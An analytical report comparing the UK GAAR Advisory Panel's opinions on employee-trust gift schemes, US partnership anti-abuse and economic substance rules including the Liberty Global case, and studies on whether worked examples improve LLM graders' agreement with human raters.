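The sub-panel found several terms of the trust odd. A "protector" could appoint and remove trustees, and the trustees needed the protector's consent for decisions affecting 15% or more of the fund. The trustees could also waive dividends, which would leave more of the company's profits for the other shareholders, the two sons. In the sub-panel's experience, these terms were more typical of a private family trust, and it considered them contrived when combined with the lack of employees.

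Neither HMRC nor the family had supplied any information about plans for C Limited or the trust, so the sub-panel assumed there were none and judged the scheme as it stood after the gift. It therefore gave the family no credit for any hope of hiring staff, and did not count against them any plan to keep the wealth in trust for generations. The approach to E Limited was different, because later dividends and appointments formed part of that case.

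### Whether meeting the conditions is enough

Mr Z's representatives argued that the purpose of section 28 is implicit in its wording, so anyone who meets its conditions automatically acts consistently with its policy. On this view, there is no need to look for a further purpose in old debates.

The argument that meeting the conditions settles the question of policy can't be right in this general form. The GAAR matters mostly for schemes that work under the letter of the law. If the argument were right, every such scheme would pass the policy part of the test, and Parliament would have had no reason to tell readers to consider principles "express or implied". The Finance Act 2013 also lets a court use public material from outside the statute, and the sub-panels did the same.

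A narrower version of the argument is much stronger. Parliament did consider family members, and section 28(6) expressly lets them receive taxable income. C Limited's trust deed kept to that limit. Official notes from 1976, when Parliament first created the exemption, state that there was no reason to refuse it if benefits from the trust would be chargeable to income tax.

The sub-panel relied on other parts of the same notes, which state that the exemption was meant for "genuine" employee trusts and not for artificial ones that were "mere media for transferring the settlor's wealth to his children". The notes justify the allowance for taxable income as a way to keep the trusts from becoming "intolerably complex" to run. The sub-panel concluded that a rule for administrative convenience couldn't be the whole reason for giving up the tax.

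The sub-panel found less help in the 1978 debates, in which Parliament considered whether to relax the exemption. At the time, the exemption required a trust to hold substantially all of a company's shares. The sub-panel found general support for wider use of employee trusts and concern about exploitation, but no clear explanation of why such trusts deserved encouragement. The only passage it quoted on their value came from a speaker outside the government, who called them "a worthwhile experiment".

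The sub-panel therefore inferred that the government, which was giving up tax, must have wanted something in return, which it described as "outcomes in the real world". It didn't have to specify those outcomes. Mr Z's family ran the same property business before and after the scheme, first as partners and then as directors. The only other result was that benefits from the trust would count as income, perhaps many years later. Mr Z's representatives had argued that Parliament considered such gifts valuable to wider society and wanted to encourage enterprise, which made it harder for them to defend a gift that changed so little.

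The inference is reasonable for C Limited, where almost nothing changed except the tax. It would be a poor guide for a family company that hired one outsider, because the sub-panel didn't say how large a real-world outcome has to be. The notes are also limited evidence of what Parliament intended, since the tax authority wrote them. In the E Limited opinion, the sub-panel called them helpful "rather than being definitive".

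The employee trust cases are in some tension with M's loan in the 2022 case, where the Panel declined to use the GAAR to fill an obvious omission. The lack of a minimum number of employees was also obvious, and HMRC had pointed it out in D29. But the Panel found M's steps ordinary and the steps in the employee trust cases contrived or abnormal, so these cases fit the pattern in the opinions on company loans.

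Parliament has since put much of the Panel's view into the conditions themselves. HMRC's *IHTM42902* explains that, from 30 October 2024, the exclusion of connected people must last for the lifetime of the trust. The donor must also have held the shares for two years, and no more than 25% of the employees who can receive income from the trust may be connected with the company's owners. Mr Z would probably have met the two-year condition with E Limited, but all four trusts would have failed the 25% limit.

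HMRC presents the changes as restoring the original policy, while a taxpayer could argue that the old law must have allowed such trusts if Parliament had to change it. Mrs Z's executors made a similar point about the consultation that preceded the changes, and the sub-panel replied that the consultation had no bearing on transactions more than seven years earlier. HMRC also says that the new exclusion confirms its existing position, but its own analysis in example D29 treats the family connection as ending at death.

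### How the Panel used its earlier opinions

In the C Limited case, the sub-panel said it knew of D29 and the two earlier opinions, but had based its view on the particular facts and "the opinions expressed are our own". The sub-panels for Mrs Z and E Limited also said they had approached their cases afresh. All four opinions were unanimous and went against the taxpayer, but the reasons varied more than the verdicts:

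| | March 2020 | October 2024 | E Limited | C Limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of D29 | Its reasoning applies | Evidence of HMRC's stance | Evidence of HMRC's stance | Mentioned but not used |
| Main evidence of policy | D29 and the 1978 debates | The 1978 debates | The 1978 debates and 1976 notes | The 1976 notes and inference |
| Shortcoming in the law | Unclear rules on relatives and employees | Arguably, benefits for relatives after death | Arguably, the same | Conditions that don't fully express the policy |
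| Signs of abuse in section 207(4) | Not relevant | Relevant | Relevant | Not applicable to inheritance tax |

The disagreement about D29 is the most important one for anyone using the examples. In 2020 the sub-panel dismissed the difference between a short-lived and a long-lived trust. In 2024 and again for E Limited, sub-panels thought taxpayers had "fairly" pointed out that D29 was about winding up a trust quickly, so they used it only to show HMRC's general stance. The 2020 reading is closer to the text, because although HMRC says in D29 that the trustees could distribute the money after S's death, it objects because there is no genuine business and there are no genuine employees.

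The sub-panels also differed on whose view the example was, calling it "the Panel's view" in 2020 and HMRC's by 2024. Both descriptions are partly true, because HMRC drafts the examples and the Panel approves them.

The two opinions of 30 January 2026 contradict each other on section 207(4). In the E Limited opinion, the sub-panel thought the section was relevant because the assets hadn't left the family's influence, but in the C Limited opinion it wrote that the section doesn't apply to inheritance tax. The contradiction didn't affect either verdict.

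The claim to have started afresh is more convincing for C Limited than for E Limited. The C Limited opinion contains a new argument about the purpose of the exemption. Much of the E Limited opinion closely follows the one on Mrs Z, including the sentences about considering the case afresh. The E Limited opinion also repeats the finding that the shortcoming lay particularly in how relatives could benefit after the donor's death. That finding fitted Mrs Z's trust deed better than Mr Z's, because the sub-panel accepted that Mr Z's deed had limited relatives to taxable income.

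Considering each case afresh is fair to taxpayers because they get a hearing on their own facts. HMRC had argued that the Panel's 2020 view applied equally to Mrs Z and to E Limited, and a sub-panel that simply agreed would have disregarded what was different about their cases. The practice also makes an earlier opinion a better guide to the next sub-panel's verdict than to its reasons. The similar verdicts are only moderate evidence of consistency, because each later sub-panel had read the earlier opinions and no case involved an active business with outside staff.

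### What HMRC changed in the published reports

HMRC published the two January 2026 reports in May 2026 and replaced them in July. The May version of the GAAR Advisory Panel's *Opinion Notice issued on 30 January 2026* (2026) on C Limited gave exact dates for Mr Z's death and for each step in the days before it. The July version mostly replaces these dates with "shortly before" and keeps only the year, 2014. HMRC also rounded the cost of the properties and the number of shares.

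The GAAR Advisory Panel's May text on E Limited also included the company's formation date, a later purchase of shares by Mr Z and the appointment of a grandchild as company secretary. HMRC removed all three details, but the verdicts and reasons stayed the same. The panel's texts on E Limited and C Limited from about September contain no further changes of substance.

The reason is probably confidentiality, because HMRC publishes opinions only if it can anonymise them. But HMRC's page lists the revised E Limited report as "first published" on 22 July, so readers can't tell from the page that an earlier version existed.

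The edits make the facts slightly harder to follow. After the rounding, C Limited issues 2.2 million shares to Mr Z and his sons together and Mr Z gives away 2.2 million, yet the sons still have 20,000. The revised E Limited report mentions only Mr Z's original 50 shares beside his sons' one each, which makes the sons' holdings look larger than they were. Neither change affects the reasoning. HMRC removed the days of the gifts but kept the year, which matters more.

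### Old schemes and new opinions

The Panel gave adverse opinions on the same scheme in 2020, 2024 and 2026, but all the gifts were made before its first opinion on any scheme, in the gold bullion case of July 2017. Mr Z made his gifts in 2014, although the opinions on them came last. Mrs A made her gift in February 2015 and Mrs Z made hers in February 2016. The donors therefore had no published opinion to ignore or be deterred by.

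D29 could have deterred people from making these gifts, because HMRC had published it by April 2013. It didn't stop these three families, and one firm of advisers went ahead with two of the schemes. But the Panel sees only people who went ahead, so its cases can't show how many others dropped the idea after reading D29. Estimating that would require comparing the number of such gifts before and after April 2013.

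D29 may also have influenced how advisers designed the schemes. The company minutes for both Mrs A and Mrs Z record that the trust would hold the shares for the long term, and their representatives later used this to distinguish their cases from D29. The opinions don't establish whether the advisers included this statement with D29 in mind or whether it is standard wording for an employee trust.

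It is also too early to learn much from a lack of newer cases. HMRC referred Mrs Z's case to the Panel about eight years after her gift, and Mr Z's nearly eleven years after his. At that pace, a scheme that began just after the March 2020 opinion would reach the Panel between about 2028 and 2031. The new conditions could explain any fall in such gifts since 30 October 2024, leaving less than five years in which to look for an effect of the Panel's opinions alone.

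## American tax rules with and without published examples

The United States has no general anti-abuse rule covering its whole tax code, though it does have narrower general clauses. One of these, the regulation on abuse of partnerships, includes worked examples. The economic substance doctrine is broader, but the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), announced in 2010 that it did not intend to publish general guidance on which transactions the doctrine covers.

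### The partnership rule

An American partnership pays no income tax, but its partners pay tax on their shares of its income. The partnership provisions, subchapter K, give partners a lot of freedom in dividing income and property. In 1994 the Treasury proposed a general clause against abusing that freedom. According to *Partnerships and Tax Avoidance*, a 1995 law journal article, tax practitioners attacked the proposal for seven months. Most agreed that the final version was much better, but it could still threaten partnerships that seemed legitimate.

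The clause, set out in Tax Notes' *Sec. 1.701-2 Anti-abuse rule*, applies when people use a partnership in a transaction with a principal purpose of substantially reducing the partners' total federal tax "in a manner that is inconsistent with the intent of subchapter K". The IRS can then recast the transaction, for instance by disregarding the partnership or reallocating its income, even if the partners followed the literal words of the law.

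To be consistent with the intent of subchapter K under the regulation, the partnership must be genuine and each transaction must have a substantial business purpose. The legal form must also match the substance, and the tax results must accurately reflect the partners' income. A distorted result is still acceptable if the provision that produces it "clearly contemplated" that result. The regulation also lists seven possible signs of abuse, such as partners who are nearly all related, but none of them creates a presumption.

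Eleven examples follow, eight permitted and three forbidden. The analysis of each permitted example concludes that the Commissioner, who heads the IRS, "cannot invoke" the clause. This gives taxpayers firmer assurance than HMRC's acceptable examples do, because the regulation binds the IRS. But the assurance is narrow. The examples do not set the boundary between permitted and forbidden transactions, and adding or removing any fact may change the outcome. HMRC similarly warns that an example is not blanket approval.

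The IRS soon dropped two of the original examples, numbers 5 and 6. In both, a family hoped to use a partnership to reduce the taxable value of gifts, and the IRS had permitted one arrangement and forbidden the other. *Final Regs Narrow Scope of Partnership Anti-Abuse Rule*, which the IRS published in April 1995, limited the clause to income taxes. Examples about gift and estate tax no longer belonged in it, so we can't infer from their removal whether the IRS had changed its mind about either verdict.

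### Two partners who leave with property

Examples 10 and 11 form an imperfect contrast pair. Both concern "basis", which is roughly what tax law treats an owner as having paid for an asset. A higher basis means a smaller taxable gain, or a larger loss, when the owner sells. If a partner leaves and takes property instead of cash, the partner's basis in the partnership carries over to that property. Under the law in the examples, the partner divided that basis between the assets in proportion to the partnership's own basis in each, regardless of what they were worth.

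In both examples the departing partner has a basis of $100 to divide (the regulation leaves the units open):

| | Example 10 | Example 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | A, a member of an established business | X, who joins in order to acquire some land |
| Assets received | An asset worth $60 and equipment worth $40 | Land worth $95 and a minor asset worth $5 |
| Partnership's basis | $40 and $40 | $5 and $5 |
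| Partner's new basis | $50 and $50 | $50 and $50 |
| Advantage | $10 of basis moved to equipment that A can write off quickly | A $45 tax loss when X sells the minor asset |
| Verdict | Permitted | Forbidden |

In both cases, the partners chose the assets with a principal purpose of exploiting the rule for dividing basis, and neither result properly reflects the partner's income. Example 10 passes because that rule is meant to simplify matters for genuine partnerships with real business purposes, and some distortion was clearly expected. X's plan fails because the second asset is an insignificant part of the deal and was included to get the tax result.

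The two examples show that a tax motive in choosing the assets isn't enough to make a distribution abusive. But the partner's reason for joining, the importance of the second asset and the size of the advantage all differ between them. Neither example settles the case of a long-standing partner who leaves for good business reasons and takes land and a trivial asset.

Planners can also work from Example 11. Suppose X had put in $120 and left with the same land and a second asset with a value and partnership basis of $25. Under the old rule, X would have had a basis of $20 in the land and $100 in the second asset, and could have sold the second asset at a tax loss of $75. That asset would now be about a fifth of the deal, so X's adviser could argue that it was no longer insignificant, although the tax loss had grown. The IRS could still have used the general clause, but it could not have relied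 on the example alone.

Congress removed this opportunity in 1997 by changing the underlying rule. Any increase in basis now goes first to assets that have risen in value. X would now have a basis of $95 in the land and $5 in the minor asset, with no loss to claim. A's advantage in Example 10 would also disappear. The regulation still contains the old arithmetic, without the kind of warning HMRC has added to its ageing examples.

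### Economic substance

The second clause began with the courts. Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit rejects invitation for full-court review of tax-avoidance case* (2026) traces it to a 1935 Supreme Court decision against a sham corporate reorganisation. Congress put it into the tax code in 2010 as section 7701(o). As the IRS's *Interim Guidance under the Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine* (2010), known as Notice 2010-62, explains, a transaction has economic substance only if it passes both parts of a test:

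- It must change the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from federal income tax.
- The taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for entering into it, again apart from federal income tax.

Before 2010, some court decisions required only one of these requirements to be met. Congress also limited the common defence that a transaction might make money. Expected profit before tax counts only if it is substantial in relation to the expected tax benefits, so a possible profit of $10,000 would do little to justify a scheme that might save $5m of tax.

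The test in section 7701(o) applies only if the economic substance doctrine is "relevant" to the transaction. Congress didn't define "relevant" and instructed readers to decide relevance as if the provision had never been enacted, so they have to work out the clause's scope from older court decisions.

A taxpayer who wrongly judges that a transaction has economic substance faces a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if they did not adequately disclose the relevant facts. Liability is strict, and Hani and Tebbs (2024) note in *Longstanding Questions on Economic Substance Penalties Resurface Amidst Rising Tide of Cases* that neither good faith nor substantial legal authority is a defence. On $10m of unpaid tax, the penalty would be $2m or $4m, even if reputable lawyers had approved the plan.

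### The call for an "angel list"

In a 2010 explanation, congressional staff had already listed four "basic business transactions" that the new law was not intended to disturb merely because the taxpayer had chosen between meaningful alternatives for tax reasons. These were funding a business with debt or shares, investing abroad through a foreign or a domestic company, organising or reorganising a corporation, and using a related company on proper commercial terms. National Law Review's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* (2026) quotes the explanation at length.

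Many commentators wanted the IRS to turn this into a longer, formal "angel list" of exempt transactions. The law firm Miller & Chevalier reports that officials consistently refused, partly because any such list would cover too much or too little. In Notice 2010-62, the IRS declined to issue general guidance on types of transaction or private rulings on whether the doctrine was relevant to a taxpayer's plan. It expected the courts to develop the answer. A few months earlier, the Treasury had turned down a request for examples in another partnership anti-abuse regulation, partly because the regulation required a "factually intensive analysis" (Federal Register, 2010).

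The officials had a good argument against listing types of transaction. Organising a corporation is usually harmless, but a planner can also use it as one step in a scheme, so exempting it outright would protect some abuse. If the list names forbidden types instead, readers may infer that anything it omits is allowed.

These objections are weaker against worked examples, which include facts and reasons. Example 10, for instance, doesn't exempt every distribution of property to a departing partner. The Treasury's point about facts can even support publishing examples, since taxpayers who must predict a fact-intensive judgement need to see which facts count. Examples also restrain officials, because an examiner who wanted to challenge someone in A's position would have to explain how the case differed from Example 10.

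Court decisions were a poor substitute in the early years. A case law survey in Tax Notes found it "difficult, if not impossible" to draw firm conclusions about facts beyond those already decided, and called for guidance on common business transactions. New York's state bar association had commented in detail on the Notice in January 2011, according to Tax Notes (2011). The IRS later issued a second notice covering the penalty and the meaning of "transaction".

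### Approval inside the IRS

The IRS instead restricted its own examiners. According to Hani and Tebbs, within months of the 2010 law, the division for large businesses required a senior executive's approval before an examiner could propose the penalty. From July 2011, examiners also needed approval to apply the doctrine itself. They first had to consider 18 factors suggesting that the doctrine was not appropriate, then answer seven questions, and the answer to any one of them could stop the request. If another legal doctrine fitted the case better, they had to use that one. The executive had to consult IRS lawyers before deciding.

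The 18 factors partly served as an angel list, because they directed examiners away from certain transactions. But they gave taxpayers much less protection than an example in a regulation. In April 2022 the division issued an internal memorandum that deleted all but one of the factors and required approval from the examiner's immediate supervisor instead of the executive. Examiners must still consult local lawyers on novel or significant issues, but they can now use the doctrine alongside other doctrines.

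Courts had issued fewer than 15 decisions applying section 7701(o) by June 2024. Hani and Tebbs attribute this partly to the approval rules and partly to delay, since the section covers only transactions after March 2010 and tax disputes take years to reach court. The penalty may also have deterred some schemes. The UK's Advisory Panel had issued more than 15 opinions by 2022 under a newer rule, but most of them concerned one kind of scheme.

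### Three forbidden situations

The IRS partly reversed its policy in June 2024. In Revenue Ruling 2024-14 (IRS, 2024), the agency described three situations in which related people use a partnership to shift basis and said it would challenge them under the economic substance doctrine.

Mondaq's *The I.R.S.'s Multifaceted Scrutiny Of Partnership Basis-Shifting Transactions* describes one version in which a partnership gives an asset with a high basis to a partner whose own basis is low. The asset's basis falls to the partner's level, and the partnership can raise the basis of its remaining assets by the same amount. If it can write those assets off quickly or plans to sell them, the group saves tax. Because the partners are related, the one who receives the asset may not mind its lower basis.

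The ruling gives taxpayers notice, but all three of its situations describe forbidden transactions. It has no equivalent of Example 10 for related partners who distribute property for ordinary business reasons.

In July 2025, 20 of the 26 Republicans on the House tax committee asked the IRS to withdraw the ruling, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Republicans Call on IRS to Nix Guidance on Economic Substance* (2025). They argued that it effectively let the agency treat the economic substance doctrine as a general anti-abuse rule. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Smucker (2025), they also complained that the IRS had skipped the question of whether the doctrine was relevant.

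The IRS has kept the ruling but moved to drop the reporting rules that accompanied it. Cadwalader's *IRS Finds Insufficient Basis For Basis-Shifting Reporting Regs* (2026) reports that the IRS proposed in March 2026 to withdraw those rules retroactively, after estimating that they would cost taxpayers and advisers $163m a year. Days later, a senior Treasury official said the government was still pursuing basis-shifting transactions. Mondaq's September 2026 account also treats the IRS's position as unchanged.

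### A scheme made of basic transactions

The courts have since disagreed about relevance. In *Patel* (2025), a case about payments to purported insurance companies, the Tax Court held that judges must decide whether the doctrine is relevant before they apply the two-part test. It then found the doctrine relevant and upheld a 40% penalty.

The more revealing case is *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America*, which the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in April 2026. Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, was about to sell its stake in a Belgian business to its British parent at a gain of $2.4bn. Under a 2017 law, it could treat the gain as a deductible dividend if the Belgian business had enough accumulated earnings. So in three steps it used internal securities and debts to create $4.8bn of earnings on paper. Those earnings would normally have been taxable too,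 but only for a US shareholder who owned the business on the last day of the business's tax year. Liberty Global made the sale, the fourth step, shortly before that day.

The company admitted that the first three steps failed both parts of the test, but argued that the doctrine wasn't relevant to those steps because they were basic business transactions, such as organising a corporation. The judges ruled two to one that a scheme isn't exempt just because its steps might be acceptable separately. They held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer mechanically uses the tax code to get a benefit that Congress didn't intend.

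The Liberty Global case supports the officials who had refused to issue an angel list. The company tried to build a scheme from transactions on a short, informal list of safe ones. The congressional staff had foreseen this problem and warned that a transaction may meet a tax provision's requirements and still be part of a series that lacks economic substance. A formal list without that warning would have given the company a stronger argument.

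It is less clear whether the decision will help anyone plan. National Law Review points out that the company hardly contested the lower court's account of what Congress intended, so the appeals judges didn't have to explain how to establish that intention in a harder case. Judge Allison Eid, who dissented, would decide whether the doctrine is relevant by looking at how courts had applied it in the past. In *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026), the full Tenth Circuit declined by nine votes to three to rehear the case, and she objected that the majority's test relied too much on courts and the government to provide clarity. Her test would tie judges more closely to precedent, but taxpayers would still have to generalise from a small and varied set of cases.

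Liberty Global announced in November 2026 that it would ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Latest Tax Updates* (2026). The company had sued for a refund of about $110m, and in a related case the government is trying to collect about $284m in tax and penalties for the same year.

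## Experiments that add examples to grading rubrics

Researchers can test whether examples help a grader by having it score the same essays with and without them, then comparing its scores with people's. Nobody can run this test on the Advisory Panel by sending it the same tax scheme twice, once with a worked example in the guidance and once without. The experiments below all measure ordinary quality, such as how good an essay, a summary or an exam answer is. None tests a clause against exploits or involves a model trying to trick the grader. Most also change several things at once, so an improvement may not be due to the examples.

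### Three examples or eighteen

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score school essays that trained people had already scored. Both models date from 2024, so the results may not apply to current models.

The essays came from three tasks. In one, 8th-grade students argued for an opinion, and in the other two, 10th-grade students responded to a text they had read. The original scoring instructions contained between 10 and 18 sample essays with their scores. Huynh and colleagues gave the graders either the full set or only three samples, one with a high score, one medium and one low. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

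| Task | Examples | GPT-4o and people | Llama and people | GPT-4o and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion essay | Full set | 0.437 | 0.576 | 0.639 |
| | Three | 0.387 | 0.571 | 0.623 |
| First reading task | Full set | 0.695 | 0.700 | 0.825 |
| | Three | 0.687 | 0.699 | 0.812 |
| Second reading task | Full set | 0.629 | 0.666 | 0.790 |
| | Three | 0.644 | 0.680 | 0.782 |

The extra examples clearly helped GPT-4o on the opinion essays, but on the second reading task both graders agreed with people significantly better when they had only three examples. Huynh and colleagues suggest this may be because the samples for that task, unlike those for the other two, came without explanations of their scores. That would support HMRC's practice of publishing reasons with its verdicts. But the second reading task was also the only one with a specially written rubric rather than a general one, so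 the type of rubric could be the cause instead.

The last column measures consistency. On the second reading task, with the full set, the two graders agreed slightly more with each other, but both agreed slightly less with people. The differences are tiny, but they show that one kind of agreement can rise while the other falls.

The same researchers also compared grading with examples to grading without them. The graders and three experts rated the same 250 responses for how well each followed its instructions. With three examples, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts rose from 0.536 to 0.585 and Llama's from 0.470 to 0.578. Neither gain was statistically significant, though a sample of this size could easily miss a real effect. The graders' agreement with each other fell from 0.752 to 0.724.

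Agreement among the experts affected GPT-4o's tau far more than the examples did. Without examples, tau was 0.792 on responses that all three experts had scored the same, and 0.220 where all three had given different scores. Three examples raised these figures only to 0.803 and 0.268. Part of the gap is arithmetic, since the average of three different scores on a five-point scale always lies between 2 and 4, which makes the responses hard to rank. But the results also suggest that a few examples don't help much when experts disagree.

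### Examples, context and separate calls

Huynh and colleagues found the largest improvements with rubrics they had edited in several ways. They tested three versions of grading on 13 criteria, such as organisation and word choice, for the same three essay tasks. The grader scored all the criteria for an essay in one call in the first version, and each criterion in a separate call in the second. The third, "edited" version kept the separate calls and added background information and three scored essays to them.

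Separate calls can change verdicts by themselves. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested graders that apply several criteria at once, and found that only a third of samples kept fully consistent verdicts when the accompanying criteria changed. So comparing the first version with the third would credit the examples with too much. Averaging the published figures over the criteria for each task helps to separate the edits:

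| Agreement with people | One call | Separate calls | Separate calls, context and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, opinion essay | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.535 |
| GPT-4o, first reading task | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o, second reading task | 0.582 | 0.575 | 0.620 |
| Llama, opinion essay | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.520 |
| Llama, first reading task | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
| Llama, second reading task | 0.573 | 0.613 | 0.625 |

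Adding context and examples significantly improved GPT-4o's agreement with people on all 13 criteria, while separate calls barely helped. Llama gained mainly from the separate calls. When Huynh and colleagues added context and examples, Llama's agreement with people rose significantly on two criteria and fell significantly on three, all three for the opinion essays. The largest fall was for word choice, from 0.547 to 0.507.

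Even GPT-4o's gain can't be attributed to the examples alone, because context was added along with them. For the opinion essays, most of that context was about the examples. The grader was told that experts had picked them to show a range of skill and that it should rely on them heavily. It was also told to score unfinished essays on the work the student had done, which could have changed scores without any examples.

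GPT-4o also had more room to improve. With every edit, its average on the opinion essays was about the same as Llama's with separate calls alone. The examples may have only helped the weaker grader catch up with the better one.

The edits made the two graders agree more on 12 of the 13 criteria. One of the 12 was word choice in the opinion essays, where their agreement rose from 0.616 to 0.639 while Llama's agreement with people fell. A developer who looked only at agreement between the graders would have counted that as an improvement.

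On the instruction-following task, context and examples did not significantly change either grader's yes-or-no verdicts. Huynh and colleagues point out that the essay examples shared a task and rubric with the essay being graded, whereas the instruction-following examples had different instructions and questions. This is a bad sign for general anti-exploit clauses, which have to cover many kinds of work, so their examples will usually come from a different task than the one being graded.

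### Sample answers in brackets

An example can also be much shorter than a scored essay. For *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had experts write 2,593 criteria for long research reports produced by AI systems. Some criteria include a few sample answers in brackets. For instance, a criterion that requires reliable health data might list the National Library of Medicine and CDC Wonder, a US public health database.

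These lists resemble a partial answer key, and the grader's instructions describe the listed answers as correct but not exhaustive. The lists contain no case, verdict or reasons, so they are not worked examples like HMRC's.

To measure their effect, the researchers had a language model delete the bracketed lists and leave the rest of each criterion alone. In a second test, a model expanded the original criteria into sentences of about 100 words. They compared the grader's verdicts with those of nine experts on reports from three research systems, using macro-F1. The ranges cover the three systems:

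| Verdicts allowed | Examples deleted | Original criteria | Expanded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.696 to 0.733 | 0.721 to 0.760 | 0.508 to 0.564 |
| Yes, partly or no | 0.523 to 0.539 | 0.557 to 0.567 | 0.371 to 0.417 |

Sharma and colleagues put the benefit of examples at 2% to 4% and the damage from expansion at 15% to 20%. Their detailed figures differ slightly. On a 100-point scale, examples raised scores by 1.2 to 3.6 points, and expansion lowered them by 15.0 to 21.6. As a share of the original score, the loss from expansion was larger, at 26% to 34%.

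The benefit of examples is less certain than the damage. The figures for the original criteria match those reported elsewhere in the paper for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the test apparently used only that grader. The researchers give no margins of error. The experts presumably worked from the original wording. If so, deleting the lists left the grader with less information than the experts had, which would reduce agreement even if the lists did not make the criteria clearer.

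The expansion test is not evidence against examples, because the expanded criteria contained more of them. The model's instructions were to add examples, definitions, boundary conditions and "any information that may be missing". Suppose a criterion requires a report to mention a drug's side effects, and the model adds nausea, liver damage and interactions with alcohol. A grader may then fail a report that mentions only nausea, although the experts passed it. Sharma and colleagues similarly blame shifts in meaning and emphasis. Their result is a good reason to check machine-written additions against the original criterion before using them.

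### Tests of examples alone

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report a cleaner test in *Autorubric*. Gemini 3 Flash made 819 yes-or-no decisions about students' answers to college chemistry questions, first with no examples and then with five answers that people had marked. Its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 decisions but introduced 32 errors, so more than a third of the changes were for the worse, although some may be ordinary variation between runs. Because many of the decisions concern the same student's answer, Rao and Callison-Burch describe the gain only for this sample and don't claim that it is statistically significant.

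They also balanced passing and failing examples so that the grader wouldn't infer that most answers should pass or that most should fail. A developer who illustrates a clause only with exploits would skip this precaution.

Two other studies found gains. *Elmes* (2026), which covers AI tutoring, reports that examples reduced the average gap between grader and expert scores by 20% for Claude and GPT-4.1, though experts had to spend time scoring the examples. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, had three models rate health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. With examples, the models' average correlation with human scores rose from 0.081 to 0.122, which is still very weak. The larger change was in the spread of the models' scores, which rose from about a third of the human spread to nearly two thirds.

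The broadest test found no overall benefit from adding examples. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tried 18 models on 20 human-labelled datasets of text, images, audio and video. For each item, they took three human labels, replaced one with the model's and checked how well the three still agreed. A model passed if they could show statistically that the swap increased disagreement by less than 10%. Models passed in 75 of 201 combinations of model and dataset without examples, and in 71 with them.

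Models differed widely within these totals. With examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from passing on 65% of its datasets to 80%, while GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 41% to 29%. Omar and colleagues also varied the number of examples. More could help, but the trends were mixed and depended on the dataset. A pass-or-fail test can miss small gains, so examples may still have improved grading by two or three points, as they did on the chemistry answers. But the results do show that examples don't reliably make a poor grader adequate.

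None of these studies varied only the order of the examples, although Huynh and colleagues cite 2022 work by Yao Lu and others in which reordering the examples in a prompt substantially changed models' results on classification tasks. The studies also didn't compare the same examples with and without reasons, which would be the most useful test for people who write guidance like HMRC's.

### Official answers

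Exam markers often have an official answer, which is an unusually helpful example because it responds to the same question they are marking and deserves full marks. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, measured how much the official answer contributes to grading. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, graded answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams. Lin measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the graders.

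With the full rubric, the correlation was 0.880. It was essentially the same, 0.888, when Lin removed the criteria but kept the official answer. When Lin removed the official answer too, the correlation fell to 0.628 and the average score rose by about 7% of full marks. The graders could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question, which they could solve themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread between the scores shrank to about a third.

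*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found a similar result for bar exam essays in Thailand. Three graders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 when given both the grading regulation and the model answer. Alpha was 0.57 without the regulation and 0.47 without the model answer. Human examiners given both documents reached only 0.36.

Both studies measure consistency. Lin used no human markers, though the graders gave blank papers zero and official answers nearly full marks. The Thai graders agreed with each other more than the examiners did, but that doesn't show they understood the law better.

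A sample answer may help only if it contains something the grader couldn't have produced itself. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) removed machine-written sample solutions from the input of two small Llama models that scored short answers, and macro-F1 fell by only 0.1 points on average.

A clause against exploits can't have an official answer for every case, because it is meant to cover work that nobody foresaw. Its worked examples have to help with cases that differ from them, so they probably can't match the large effects of official answers.

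### Rewriting the clauses that divide graders

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a way to find the parts of a rubric that need clarifying without asking people for new labels. They used three collections that people had already scored: news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and chat about factual topics (USR). The graders were three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The procedure had five steps:

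1. Split the rubrics into 75 short clauses, using HealthBench's 34 criteria as they stood.
2. Have all five graders apply every clause to a development sample, about a fifth of the material, and give brief reasons.
3. Count how often pairs of graders reached different verdicts on each clause. Five graders make ten pairs, so a three-to-two split counts as six disagreements out of ten.
4. For each quality under assessment, such as a summary's coherence, pick the most contested clauses, up to five and never more than half. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote each one after seeing the disputed items and the graders' reasons.
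5. If the graders had unanimously passed some items and unanimously failed others under a clause, attach up to two pairs of these as examples.

Some clauses might improve just from being edited, so Han and Kim made a control version of each rubric. In it, the same model edited an equal number of clauses, drawn at random from those the procedure hadn't chosen, under the same rule for examples. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance, and counted a change in Krippendorff's alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its confidence interval excluded zero. The evaluation took 129,770 requests.

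| | Alpha, compared with the original rubric | Alpha, compared with the control | Agreement with people, compared with the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

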